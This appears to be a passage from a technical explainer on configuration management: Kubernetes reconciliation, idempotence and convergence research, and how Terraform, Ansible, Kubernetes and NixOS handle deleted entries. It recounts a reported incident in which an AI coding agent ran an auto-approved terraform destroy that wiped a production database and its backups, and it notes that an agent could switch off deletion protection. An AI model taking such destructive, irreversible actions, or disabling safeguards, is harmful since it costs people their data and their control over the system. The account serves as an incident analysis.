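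They also used agents running on an inexpensive model to write recipes for 110 recent flaws, at an average of $0.73 each. A separate agent then ran the tests and accepted 60 recipes. The researchers checked 12 of those by hand and found no false successes, although a few recipes that had passed later failed on the project's automatic test servers.

### From two replicas to three in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, a description takes the form of a *manifest*, a text file that specifies an object and its desired properties. This one specifies three copies of a web server:

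```
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: web}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: web}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: example/web:1.4
```

A Deployment is an object for running identical copies of a program. Each copy, or *replica*, runs in a *pod*, a group of one or more containers on the same machine. The `template` describes the pods, and the label `app: web` connects them to the Deployment.

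The command `kubectl apply` sends the manifest to the API server, which stores it as an object. Users normally write the object's `spec`, which holds the desired state, and programs called *controllers* write its `status`, which holds the state Kubernetes has most recently observed.

Suppose two replicas are running, and the user changes `replicas: 2` to `replicas: 3` and applies the file:

1. The API server checks the manifest, stores the new number and raises the object's `generation`, a counter of changes to the `spec`, from 7 to 8. At this point `kubectl` reports success.
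2. The Deployment controller copies the number to a ReplicaSet, a second object that looks after the pods made from one version of the template.
3. The ReplicaSet controller counts two pods and creates an object for a third.
4. The scheduler chooses a machine for the new pod.
5. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on that machine, starts the container and updates the pod's `status`.
6. The controllers update the `status` of the ReplicaSet and the Deployment, which eventually shows three ready replicas.

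An agent therefore can't take the message from `kubectl` as proof that three replicas are running. Reading the `status` immediately afterwards can also mislead the agent, because the `status` may still describe the old request. The agent can check this by comparing the `observedGeneration` field with the object's `generation`. If `observedGeneration` is 7 and `generation` is 8, the Deployment controller hasn't yet dealt with the change.

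Suppose someone deletes one of the three pods. The ReplicaSet controller counts two and creates another, usually within seconds. The replacement has a new name, and it lacks the old pod's files unless the manifest attaches persistent storage. If only the program inside a pod crashes, the kubelet restarts it in the same pod. If a machine stops responding, Kubernetes by default waits five minutes after marking it unreachable before replacing its pods, since the fault may be a brief network failure. During that time the site runs on fewer replicas than the manifest specifies.

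### Why a controller looks at the current difference

The ReplicaSet controller runs a *reconciliation loop*, which in outline is very short:

```
repeat:
  desired  = spec.replicas
  observed = number of active pods that match the selector
  if observed < desired: create (desired - observed) pods
  if observed > desired: delete (observed - desired) pods
  update status
```

The controller does receive events, such as the deletion of a pod, but it treats them only as a reason to compare again. If a program instead created one pod for every "pod deleted" message, and two of the site's three pods disappeared while it was restarting, it would miss both messages and leave the site with one replica indefinitely. If it received a message twice, it would create one pod too many. A controller that compares would find one pod instead of three and create two more. The controller can also skip outdated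 requests. If a user sets the number to ten and corrects it to three a moment later, the controller may never act on the ten.

In practice the controller needs a little memory, because it reads from a local copy of the objects that can lag behind the API server. It keeps track of the pods it has just created so that it doesn't create them again. A loop can also fail to settle, for instance if two controllers keep setting the same field to different values. Researchers have proved convergence only for particular controllers.

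The controllers compare the pods with the stored object and never read the user's file. If an administrator edits the stored object to cut the number of replicas, Kubernetes removes pods to match. The change lasts until someone applies the old file again. Many teams run a tool such as Argo CD, which can reapply the files from a shared repository automatically. With that setting on, the administrator's edit can disappear, as the Puppet user's night-time repairs did.

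### When several writers share an object

Suppose the user adds an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts the number of replicas to match the load. During a busy hour, it raises `spec.replicas` from three to six. The user then changes the image version in the manifest, which still contains `replicas: 3`, and applies the file. If Kubernetes accepted every value in the file, the site would lose half its replicas because of an unrelated edit.

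Running `kubectl apply` with `--server-side` prevents this. The API server records which writer owns each field, and stores this record in the object under `managedFields`. The autoscaler took ownership of `replicas` when it changed the value to six, so the server rejects the user's request with a conflict. The user can delete the `replicas` line and leave the number to the autoscaler, or change the line to six and share ownership. They can also take over the field with `--force-conflicts`, which a supervisor should look for in an agent's commands.

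If the user deletes the line before the autoscaler has changed the field, the user is still the field's only owner, and the API server resets `replicas` to its default value of one.

This protection also depends on the writers having different names. By default, `kubectl` uses the same name for everyone, so two agents that keep it count as one owner. The second can overwrite the first one's values without a conflict, and if the second agent's manifest leaves out a field that the first agent set, the server removes that field. Giving each agent its own name with `--field-manager` avoids this, and the object then shows which agent set each field. Only apply requests produce these conflicts, so a program that sends an ordinary update can change a field and become its owner without any warning.

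### When each tool acts

| Tool | When it makes changes | How long a change made by hand lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ansible | During a run, one task at a time | Until the next run, if a task covers it |
| Terraform | During an apply, after computing a plan | Until the next apply, if the description covers it |
| NixOS | During a switch, after building a complete new system | Until the next switch for links in `/etc`; indefinitely for data in `/var` |
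| Kubernetes | Continuously | Seconds for a deleted pod; until the next apply for an edited `spec` |

Ansible, Terraform or a NixOS switch can run on a timer, but they don't change the system between runs. An agent that stops a faulty service by hand on an Ansible-managed machine will normally find it still stopped an hour later. If the agent deletes the service's pods in Kubernetes instead, Kubernetes replaces them within seconds with new ones that have the same fault, and it keeps doing so until the agent changes the `spec`.

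## Idempotence and convergence: definitions, proofs and tests

Kubernetes continuously compares the system with its description and corrects any differences, and people rerun Ansible and Terraform after a failed attempt. A rerun helps only if it does no damage and the system ends up in the described state. Both requirements have short mathematical definitions, which researchers have used to prove that some descriptions are safe to repeat and to find faults in many others.

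### Three definitions

Let s be the state of a system and f(s) its state after a tool applies a description. Then f(f(s)) is the state after two runs. A run that ends in an error also counts as a result. S is the set of starting states that the description should handle, and G, the goal set, is the set of all states that satisfy the description. g stands for another description, or another task in the same description.

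```
Idempotence:         for every s in S, f(f(s)) = f(s)
Convergence:         for every s in S, there is a number n such that
                     the state is in G after n runs of f, or any more
Order independence:  for every s in S, f(g(s)) = g(f(s))
```

The command `echo 'LC_ALL=C' >> /etc/environment` is not idempotent, because each run adds a line. It still converges if the goal is for the last LC_ALL line to read `LC_ALL=C`. On the file with no final line break, the first run damages the LANG line, but the second run reaches the goal and later runs stay there. A command that does nothing is idempotent, but it converges only from states already in the goal set.

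Idempotence makes convergence easier to check. The state after the first run is also the state after every later run, so a tester only has to find out whether f(s) is in G.

Real machines never satisfy the equation exactly, since logs grow and timestamps change. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) therefore use a looser definition from Couch and Sun's *On the Algebraic Structure of Convergence* (2003). Running a task twice must be equivalent to running it once, and the tester decides which differences count. Hummer and colleagues also call idempotence a requirement for convergence. The `echo` command shows that it isn't required under the definition above, although few administrators would want a file that grows on every run.

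If an idempotent operation f changes anything, the new state alone is not always enough to recover the old one. Suppose an undo operation u could always do so, so that u(f(s)) = s for every state s. Applying u to both sides of f(f(s)) = f(s) gives f(s) = s, which means that f never changed anything. For example, once a task has set a line to `LC_ALL=C`, the file no longer shows the old value. A tool that offers rollback therefore has to keep a copy of the old state, as Nix does with its generations.

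### Safe steps that combine badly

A description made entirely of idempotent steps can still fail on its second run. Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015), in *Rehearsal*, give this example for Puppet, which also calls its descriptions manifests:

```
file{"/dst": source => "/src" }
file{"/src": ensure => absent }
File["/dst"] -> File["/src"]
```

The first line makes `/dst` a copy of `/src`, the second makes sure that `/src` doesn't exist, and the arrow puts the copying first. Copying a file twice gives the same copy, and deleting a file that has already gone does nothing, so each step is idempotent alone. Together they behave like this:

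| | `/src` | `/dst` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | "hello" | – | |
| After the first run | – | "hello" | success |
| After the second run | – | "hello" | error, nothing to copy |

An agent asked to move a settings file could easily write this. The machine is in the right state after one run, but every later run reports a failure. Specifying the contents of `/dst` directly, instead of naming a file to copy, would avoid the problem.

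This happens because the order of the two steps matters. If f and g are idempotent and their order never matters, running both twice gives f(g(f(g(s)))). Swapping the middle pair turns this into f(f(g(g(s)))), which equals f(g(s)), so the combination is idempotent too. If the order does matter, the combination may or may not be idempotent. For example, the two Ansible tasks that set LC_ALL to different values always produce the same final file, although they change it twice per run.

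Another manifest from Shambaugh and colleagues never settles at all. It asks for Perl to be absent and the Go compiler to be present, in that order. On Ubuntu 14.04, the Go package needs Perl. Puppet checks which packages are installed before it issues any commands, and this happens:

| Run | Installed before | Puppet's action | Installed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perl and Go | removes Perl, which also removes Go | neither |
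| 2 | neither | installs Go, which also installs Perl | Perl and Go |

The third run is the same as the first, and Puppet reports no error in any run. Reordering the steps cannot help, because the goal set is empty. Ubuntu 14.04 has no state in which this Go package is installed and Perl is not.

### The same result or the same steps

Burgess built CFEngine around convergence. Each operation should bring the machine from any starting state to a fixed point, a state that repeating the operation does not change. An administrator can then apply a description of the desired state without knowing the machine's history.

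Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, disagreed. They predicted that the cheapest way to keep two machines behaving identically is always to make the same changes in the same order on both. They sorted management methods into three kinds. Under divergence, machines drift from any common baseline. Under convergence, they move towards a baseline that covers part of each disk. Under congruence, which the paper recommends, each machine's disk fully matches a complete description, except for users' data.

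Traugott and Brown's objection concerns the parts of a machine that a convergent tool does not manage. By their account, a typical site manages at most a few hundred files. Two machines can both satisfy the description and still differ in a library that nobody listed, and next month's update may then work on one and fail on the other. Nobody knows which files future changes will depend on, so nobody can say which differences matter or when convergence is complete. They knew of no site that had gone from divergence to congruence by convergence alone. They add that an administration tool runs on the machine it is changing, so an update can alter the tool's own behaviour, which makes an untested order of changes risky.

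Traugott's tool, ISconf, began in 1994 as a quick way to control 300 machines. It replays the same changes in the same order on every machine. Traugott and Brown suggest testing whether a site is congruent by asking how its staff would rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine. At a congruent site, the staff could replay years of changes unattended in about an hour and restore only users' data from backup.

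In terms of the definitions, Traugott and Brown object that a convergent tool's goal set is too large, because it contains many different disk states. They don't dispute that the tool reaches that set. Their criticism is fair for most descriptions, including the LC_ALL task, which any machine with the right line in one file satisfies.

ISconf's weakness is that it assumes nothing else changes the machine. If someone installs a package by hand, the package stays, and later steps run on a machine that no longer matches the one used for testing. Burgess treats such disturbances as normal, and a convergent operation still gives a predictable result for the part of the machine it covers. Traugott and Brown concede that convergent tools are better at such self-repair. A congruent site needs separate monitoring to detect a deviation, and the usual response is to rebuild the machine.

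They also concede that a convergent tool can achieve congruence if every machine starts from the same known baseline and the changes don't interact, which is order independence again. But they complain that most sites don't use the tools this way.

In *A Theory of Closure Operators*, Couch and Chiarini try to make interacting operations less troublesome by distinguishing the states an operation accepts from the smaller set of states it can bring about itself. Suppose one program requires a web server to listen on any port from 8000 to 8999, and sets the port to 8000 if it is outside that range. Another program requires port 8080 and sets it. The first program accepts 8080 and leaves it alone. If it always reset the port to 8000, the two would overwrite each other indefinitely, as the two LC_ALL tasks do.

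Convergence became the more common approach. Luke Kanies rewrote ISconf in 2002 and later created Puppet, which works by convergence. Some people still wanted congruence, however. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus calls reading Traugott and Brown a career-changing moment, then explains a company's move to NixOS. NixOS rebuilds the managed part of the system from its description, so it achieves much of what Traugott and Brown wanted without replaying the machine's history.

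The better method for an agent depends on the machine. A saved list of the agent's shell commands may be good enough on a disposable server that always starts from the same image, provided that anything the commands download stays the same. On a server that has run for three years and that other people also change, the same list could do something different each time.

### Checking a Puppet manifest without running it

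Shambaugh and colleagues built Rehearsal to find faults like the copy-and-delete one by analysing the manifest. It has to deal with order first because Puppet, as they describe it, may apply resources in any order that the manifest's stated dependencies allow. If the manifest omits a settings file's dependency on a package, Puppet may try to write the file before its directory exists.

Rehearsal checks a manifest in four steps:

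1. Expand the manifest into a graph, with resources as nodes and dependencies as edges.
2. Translate each resource into a short program in a small language called FS. This language can create directories and files, copy and remove them, and test what exists at a path. It has no loops, so every program finishes.
3. Work out the possible results of running these programs in every order the graph allows.
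4. Ask Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, for a starting file system from which two orders give different results.

If Z3 proves that no such file system exists, the manifest is deterministic. This only means that each starting state has exactly one outcome, which may be an error. Rehearsal can then pick any allowed order, treat the whole manifest as one program e, and ask whether e has the same effect as e followed by e. In simplified form, the copy-and-delete manifest becomes:

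```
e  =  if (file?(/dst)) rm(/dst);
      cp(/src, /dst);
      if (file?(/src)) rm(/src)
```

On a file system that contains `/src`, running e once succeeds, but running it twice in a row stops with an error at the second `cp`, so the manifest isn't idempotent.

The difficulty is the number of possible orders, which is 720 for six resources with no stated dependencies. Rehearsal avoids checking most of them by finding resources that can be swapped without affecting the result. An ordinary check of this kind fails on packages because nearly all of them write to shared directories such as `/usr/bin`. Rehearsal treats "create this directory unless it exists" as harmless in either order. It also drops from its analysis any files that only one resource touches, including most of the 500 or more files in a package such as git.

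The researchers tried Rehearsal on 13 manifests from GitHub and Puppet's public collection. It found missing dependencies in six of them, including one previously unreported bug. Most were between a package and its settings file, and one was between a user account and that user's SSH keys. After the researchers added the dependencies, Rehearsal confirmed that all six manifests were deterministic and idempotent. Without the shortcuts, four of the 13 checks were still running after ten minutes, but with them each check took less than two seconds. An earlier prototype that tried different orders in real containers needed several hours for manifests with fewer than ten resources.

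These proofs hold for a model of the machine. Rehearsal takes a package's file list from the package manager, so it misses files that an installation script creates. Like the playbook checker from Councilman and colleagues, it can't analyse shell steps, which Puppet calls `exec`. The researchers chose 13 manifests without any. This limitation excludes many manifests if Puppet users write shell steps as often as Chef users do. In 2013, Hummer and colleagues found at least one script in 364 of 665 public Chef packages.

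### Running it twice

Hummer and colleagues tested Chef descriptions, called recipes, by running them, so their tests could cover scripts. Their framework starts a fresh container for each test, runs the tasks in order, and records the system's state, including files, permissions, users, services and open ports, before and after each task. A task fails the test if it succeeds once but, when run again, reports an error or makes another change that matters.

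The framework also interrupts recipes. It stops a four-task recipe after task 1, 2, 3 or 4, then restarts it from the beginning. This simulates a crash or a timeout, after which an agent would probably run the recipe again.

The researchers tested 298 cookbooks in 3,671 test cases, which took about five days on four machines. They found 263 non-idempotent tasks in 92 of the cookbooks. The 298 are versions of only 161 different cookbooks, so the often-quoted "almost a third" is a share of versions. The researchers chose them partly for popularity and partly to get a mixture of scripts and declarative tasks, so the figure isn't an estimate for Chef in general. Six of the 20 most popular cookbooks had non-idempotent tasks in at least one version, but four of those six had none in their latest version.

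Scripts accounted for 90 of the 263 faulty tasks. Most of the others used task types that are supposed to be declarative, including 66 tasks that manage services. The service tasks often contained custom commands for starting or restarting the service. A declarative task type therefore doesn't guarantee idempotence if its options accept shell commands.

One faulty cookbook installs the Tomcat web server in 25 tasks, of which three matter here:

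- Task 16 copies settings files as the user `tomcat`, unless `tomcat6.conf` already exists.
- Task 21 writes one of those settings files as the administrator, who then owns it.
- Task 23 creates `tomcat6.conf`.

Running the whole recipe twice works because `tomcat6.conf` exists by the second run, so Chef skips task 16. If the first run stops after task 21 or 22, `tomcat6.conf` is missing and task 16 runs again. It tries to overwrite a file that now belongs to the administrator, and the operating system blocks the write. Only two of the 23 test cases exposed this failure. Someone who checks an agent's recipe by running it twice from start to finish would miss it.

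Some of the 263 faults are less serious. A cookbook for setting the time zone writes "UTC" to a file, and its next task changes that to "Etc/UTC". Both tasks make a change on every run, so both count as faulty, although the file always ends up the same and the two names mean the same time zone. The researchers had set their framework to treat the names as different, and the cookbook would have passed under a looser definition of equivalence.

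Shambaugh and colleagues point out that testing can't cover every starting state, and this framework repeated each task at most once. But it found a bug in Chef itself that no analysis of the recipes alone would have revealed. Chef created a directory for a group that didn't exist and reported an error only on the second run. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (2016) extends this kind of testing to temporary faults, such as a network failure during a download.

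### What Anvil proves about Kubernetes controllers

A Kubernetes controller runs its loop indefinitely, while other programs change the same objects. Comparing one run with two says little about it. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, use a definition of convergence for this setting, which they call eventually stable reconciliation:

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here d is a description, desire(d) means that d is the current request, and match(d) means that the live state satisfies d. The square means "from now on" and the diamond means "at some point". So if the request stops changing, the system will at some point match it and keep matching it. This has to hold for every description and from every state the system can reach.

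Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving that they have this property. Its model of Kubernetes allows messages to arrive in any order, requests to fail and the controller to crash any number of times. The proof assumes that faults eventually stop, because a controller that kept crashing at every step could never make progress. It also assumes that Kubernetes' built-in controllers eventually stop interfering.

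Sun and colleagues built and verified three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper (a service that coordinates groups of servers), RabbitMQ (a message system) and Fluent Bit (a log collector). Each took about two and a half person-months and needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. The controllers are usable, with features and speed similar to those of the unverified versions.

The attempt to prove convergence exposed bugs, some of which also existed in widely used controllers. Sun and colleagues illustrate a common kind with this outline:

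```
if the network service does not exist:
    create the network service
    create the configuration
create the servers
```

If the controller crashes just after creating the network service, it finds the service on its next attempt and skips both steps, so the configuration never appears, however often the loop runs. As in the Tomcat recipe, the mistake is to check for one object and assume that everything else is in order.

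Another bug gave two RabbitMQ clusters the same name for their network services. The controller kept changing the shared service to suit one cluster and then the other, so neither reached a stable state. The official RabbitMQ controller had the same bug.

After the proofs, the researchers ran 993 functional tests and 854 crash tests on the three controllers and found one bug. ZooKeeper could be running with a bad configuration and refuse changes. The researchers had left this case out of their description of ZooKeeper's interface, so the proof was valid but relied on a false assumption.

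The theorem also leaves out some guarantees a user might want. It sets no deadline, so a controller that takes a month satisfies it. It also doesn't restrict what happens before the controller reaches the described state. For RabbitMQ, where removing servers can lose data, Sun and colleagues had to prove separately that the controller never reduces the number of servers. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply if the description keeps changing. Sun and colleagues reply that a controller can't know whether a request is final, so in practice it should reach any described state that stays the same for long enough. An agent that edits a manifest every minute might not allow enough time.

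The Anvil project is now working on controllers that come with Kubernetes. Thousands of other controllers exist, and testing is the only realistic way to check most of them.

### What Acto's tests found

*Acto*, by Gu, Sun and colleagues, tests operators, which are controllers that each manage one kind of application, such as a database. Of the 50 open-source operator projects it first surveys, only 17 had tests that ran the operator together with its application. In four projects examined closely, those tests changed about 1% to 2% of the available settings, and most started from a fresh installation.

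Acto generates a long series of descriptions, each changing a setting from the one before, and applies them in turn. After each change, it compares the live state with the description. It also applies the same description to a fresh installation and compares the two results. This tests convergence directly, since a description should lead to the same state from both starting points. The comparison has to skip fields that vary regardless of the description, which leaves between 71% and 80% of the fields to compare.

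Acto found 56 new bugs in eleven popular operators. Developers had confirmed 42 and fixed 30 by the time the paper appeared. Most of the bugs don't show up on a fresh installation. For example, a ZooKeeper operator failed when Acto reduced the number of servers and then raised it again. The new servers couldn't start because they reused the old servers' disks, whose membership records no longer matched the cluster. The description was an ordinary request for more servers and would have worked on a new cluster.

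In 32 of the 56 cases, the system did not reach the described state, and neither the operator nor the application reported an error. An agent that only looks for error messages would count all 32 as successes. In ten other cases, the operator couldn't recover from a bad state. Many operators wait for the application to become stable before they accept a new request. This prevents two changes from colliding, but it also blocks any request to undo a faulty change.

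*Acto* reports almost no false alarms, and a full set of tests takes 5 to 58 hours of machine time per operator. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) found another 46 bugs in ten controllers by a different method. It gives the controller a disturbed view of the cluster and compares the result with a normal run.

Better tests for the loop itself may not be enough. Gu (2026) examined 412 real failures in 13 operators and traced 42% of them to the operator's interactions with the application it manages. The operations involved are often poorly documented, and nobody has specified them formally. The bug that remained after Anvil's proof also came from such an interaction.

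### Idempotent and wrong

A description can pass an idempotence test and still do damage. One example is the faulty pattern `^LC_ALL`, without the equals sign, from the playbooks that Councilman and colleagues collected. Suppose `/etc/environment` contains these lines:

```
LANG=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL_BACKUP=de_DE.UTF-8
```

Both the second and the third line match the pattern. `lineinfile` replaces only the last match, so it writes `LC_ALL=C` over the third line and reports "changed":

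```
LANG=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=C
```

On the second run, the last match is again the third line. It already reads `LC_ALL=C`, so the module writes nothing and reports "ok":

```
LANG=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=C
```

The task is idempotent and has converged, because the last LC_ALL line has the requested value. A new login session will get the right setting, but the value of LC_ALL_BACKUP is gone. With the correct pattern, the module would have replaced the second line and left the third unchanged.

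Whether the fault shows also depends on the order of the lines. If LC_ALL_BACKUP came before LC_ALL, the last match would be the right line, so the faulty task would work correctly and a test on that file would miss the fault.

Running the task twice can't expose the mistake, because the damage happens on the first run and the second has nothing left to change. A second Terraform plan that shows no changes has the same limitation. To catch the error, a test has to compare the result with the original file and check a frame condition, which is a statement of what the change must leave as it was. Here, the condition is that every line for another variable stays the same.

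## What an end-state description leaves out

A desired-state description covers only the things it names and the condition they should end up in, so the faulty LC_ALL pattern could destroy a neighbouring line and still pass a second run. The description also leaves out the steps for reaching that condition. Some jobs, such as finding out why a website is slow, don't aim at a new state.

### What should stay the same

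The notation for idempotence and convergence also works for frame conditions, the statements of what must stay as it was:

```
Goal:             f(s) is in G
Frame condition:  every item outside A has the same value in f(s) as in s
```

A is the set of items that the change may alter. For the LC_ALL task, it contains only the LC_ALL line.

The goal describes only the final state, but the frame condition, which requires everything else to stay the same, compares that state with the earlier one. A description normally has no way to refer to the earlier state. For example, an Ansible task can require LANG to be `en_US.UTF-8`, but it can't require LANG to keep whatever value it had before. If the author writes the current value into the task instead, and a colleague deliberately changes LANG next month, the task will reverse that change the next time it runs.

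Listing everything that should stay the same isn't practical either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that each kind of action would need a separate statement for almost every property it doesn't affect. For 20 kinds of action and 500 files, that comes to nearly 10,000 statements. Logicians would prefer a general rule, called the common sense law of inertia, that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same difficulty in software.

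Configuration tools also need a rule for whatever a description omits. They don't all leave unmentioned things unchanged, so the same edit can have very different effects in different tools.

### Deleting an entry in four tools

Suppose an agent tidies up a repository and deletes the entry for something that looks unused.

| Tool | Things that were never in the description | Things whose entry the agent deletes |
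|---|---|---|
| Ansible | Stay | Stay |
| Terraform | Stay | Terraform destroys them at the next apply |
| Kubernetes | Stay | Objects stay unless someone prunes; fields lose the value from the file |
| NixOS | Data and users' own files stay | Packages and services go at the next switch; their data stays |

The Ansible row applies to whole tasks. Within a task, the effect of an omission depends on the module. `lineinfile` leaves the other lines of a file unchanged, but `template` writes the complete file, so it removes any line missing from the template.

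Ansible's modules for network equipment let the author choose. Ansible's *Deep dive on VLANS resource modules for network automation* gives an example that lists VLANs 20, 30, 40 and 50 for a switch. A VLAN is a separate virtual network that shares the switch with others. Suppose the switch already has VLAN 10, which the administrator uses to log in to it. The result depends on one word in the task:

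| `state` | VLANs on the switch afterwards |
|---|---|
| `merged` (the default) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| `replaced` | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, but the four listed ones lose any setting that the task omits |
| `overridden` | 20, 30, 40, 50 |

With `overridden`, the administrator loses the connection to the switch. Ansible's *Network Resource Modules* warns of exactly this danger.

In Terraform, deleting an entry is a normal way to delete the real object, and HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* lists it first among the methods. Renaming an entry can also delete the object. If an agent changes `aws_instance.web` to `aws_instance.frontend` because the name is clearer, Terraform treats the change as one deleted entry and one new entry, and plans to destroy the old servers and create others. A `moved` block, which links the old name to the new one, prevents this. Replacing an entry with a `removed` block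 that contains `destroy = false` makes Terraform stop managing the object without deleting it. HashiCorp suggests this for handing a resource over to another team or tool.

The setting `prevent_destroy` doesn't protect against a deleted entry. It is part of the entry, so whoever deletes the entry also deletes the protection.

Kubernetes treats fields and whole objects differently. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, the first version of a Deployment's file sets `minReadySeconds: 5` but not the number of replicas, which an administrator sets to two with a separate command. The second version specifies a newer image and omits `minReadySeconds`. Running `kubectl apply` with the second version updates the image and removes `minReadySeconds` but leaves the number of replicas at two.

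Suppose a new file omits `minReadySeconds` and another value, both set on the live object. The file alone doesn't show whether to remove or keep each one. `kubectl apply` can distinguish them because it saves a copy of the last file it applied inside the object. If that copy contains only `minReadySeconds`, `apply` removes that field and keeps the other. The commands `create` and `replace` don't keep the copy up to date, so the documentation doesn't support mixing them with `apply`. An agent that switches between these commands may leave fields in place that it meant to remove.

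Deleting a whole manifest file leaves the object it describes unchanged. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a separate `kubectl delete`, which makes the deletion explicit. `kubectl apply --prune` can delete objects whose files are gone, but both versions of it are still in alpha in Kubernetes 1.37, although the older one dates back to version 1.5. If an agent runs `kubectl apply --prune` in one subfolder, it may delete objects whose files are in other folders.

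Removing a service from a NixOS configuration leaves its data under `/var` unchanged. If an agent removes a database server and someone restores the line a day later, the server will normally start with its old data. The same edit to a Terraform configuration can permanently delete the database's data.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club's course platform. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

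Grigorev was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, and had Anthropic's Claude Code run the Terraform commands. He added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate. The evening then went as follows:

1. At about 10 p.m., the agent ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one. Terraform therefore had no record of any existing resource and began to create everything in the description again.
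2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the apply, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line program and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including its state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
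5. The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the deletions this way and would run `terraform destroy`. It argued that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.
6. He checked the course platform and found it down. The database, the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers and the machine for remote logins had all gone.

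The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. What went wrong is easier to see from the contents of the state file at each stage:

| Resources in the state file | Resources in AWS | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Production | `terraform apply`, cancelled partway | Creates duplicates |
| Duplicates | Production and duplicates | Deletions through AWS's own program | Removes duplicates |
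| Production, after the old file's return | Production and any remaining duplicates | `terraform destroy` | Deletes production |

Both Terraform commands worked as designed. `apply` creates whatever is in the description but missing from the state file. `destroy`, according to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, removes every resource in the state and nothing that Terraform manages elsewhere, so it would have left in place any duplicate missing from the restored file. The agent's argument for using `destroy` was sound while the state file listed only duplicates, but by then the file listed other resources.

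Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake accounts for the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the production database until the correct, older state file was restored, because the database wasn't on the command's list before then.

Grigorev had given the agent a frame condition in ordinary language: leave the existing infrastructure alone. `terraform destroy` has no way to express such a condition, because its target state is that nothing in the state file exists. The command normally lists what it will delete, warns that there is no undo and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation.

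Grigorev also couldn't see any of the backups that AWS had made every night at 2 a.m. AWS's support staff told him that the request to delete the database had included deleting its snapshots. In Terraform's AWS provider, the `delete_automated_backups` option controls this for a database, and it is on by default. If a description doesn't mention backups, Terraform therefore has them deleted whenever it deletes the database.

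Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer within about 40 minutes. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers fairly quickly with Terraform, because the description had enough information to re-create them. It contained none of the students' work.

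He then made several changes:

- The state file is now in shared storage on AWS, so it no longer depends on one computer.
- Terraform and AWS both have deletion protection switched on.
- Extra backups exist outside Terraform's control, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- Every night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and then stops it. The copy from the night before is deleted only afterwards.
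- The agent can no longer run commands or write files. Grigorev reads each plan and runs Terraform himself.

Shared storage for the state file would have prevented the duplicates, and so the accident, but it wouldn't help if an agent ran `terraform destroy` with the right file from the start. Deletion protection would help in that case, although Grigorev points out that someone can still switch it off from the command line. The nightly job addresses another weakness, since he had relied on backups without ever testing a full restore. The agent's original advice to set up the new site separately would probably have been the simplest safeguard, because it would have kept the production database out of the state file that the agent was working with.

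### The same end by a worse route

A change takes a system through a series of states, and a description restricts only the last one. When a new disk image forces Terraform to replace two web servers, the number still running depends on the order of the steps:

```
Default:                 2 -> 0 -> 2
create_before_destroy:   2 -> 4 -> 2
```

Both routes end with two servers that match the description, but the first takes the website down. The second needs room for four servers, so it fails in an account with a limit of three. It can also leave a short gap in service, because Terraform counts a server as created once AWS reports that the machine is running, and its web server program may need another minute to accept connections.

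For a database, `create_before_destroy` is much less useful. Suppose the user edits a description to encrypt a database's disk, which AWS can't do in place. Terraform creates a new, empty, encrypted database and then deletes the old one. There may be hardly any downtime, and the result is one encrypted database, as the description requires. But someone has to copy the data across between the two steps, and the description doesn't mention the data.

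Deletion protection, which can be set in Terraform or in AWS, stops such a change before any damage occurs. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` would have blocked the `terraform destroy` in Grigorev's case, but it has no effect on other programs, including the AWS command-line program that the same agent was using a few minutes earlier. AWS's own deletion protection blocks the request whichever program sends it. An agent with permission to change the database's settings can turn off AWS's protection first, so it is only reliable if the agent's account lacks that permission.

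The author of an Ansible playbook decides much of how a system reaches its end state. Ansible's *Error handling in playbooks* gives the example of a software upgrade in a data centre. The playbook first shuts off the load balancers, which pass users' requests to the servers. It then stops the software, upgrades it and switches the load balancers back on. If one load balancer fails to shut off, a setting called `any_errors_fatal` stops the playbook before it touches the servers.

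An agent could delete the steps that turn the load balancers off before an upgrade and back on afterward, judging them unnecessary because the load balancers are on at both the start and the end. The final state would be the same, but during the upgrade the load balancers would keep sending users to servers that weren't running.

A playbook can also limit how far a bad upgrade spreads. With `serial: 10` and `max_fail_percentage: 30`, Ansible works on ten servers at a time and stops if more than three in a batch fail. The failure rate must exceed the percentage, so stopping when two servers out of four fail requires a setting of 49 rather than 50.

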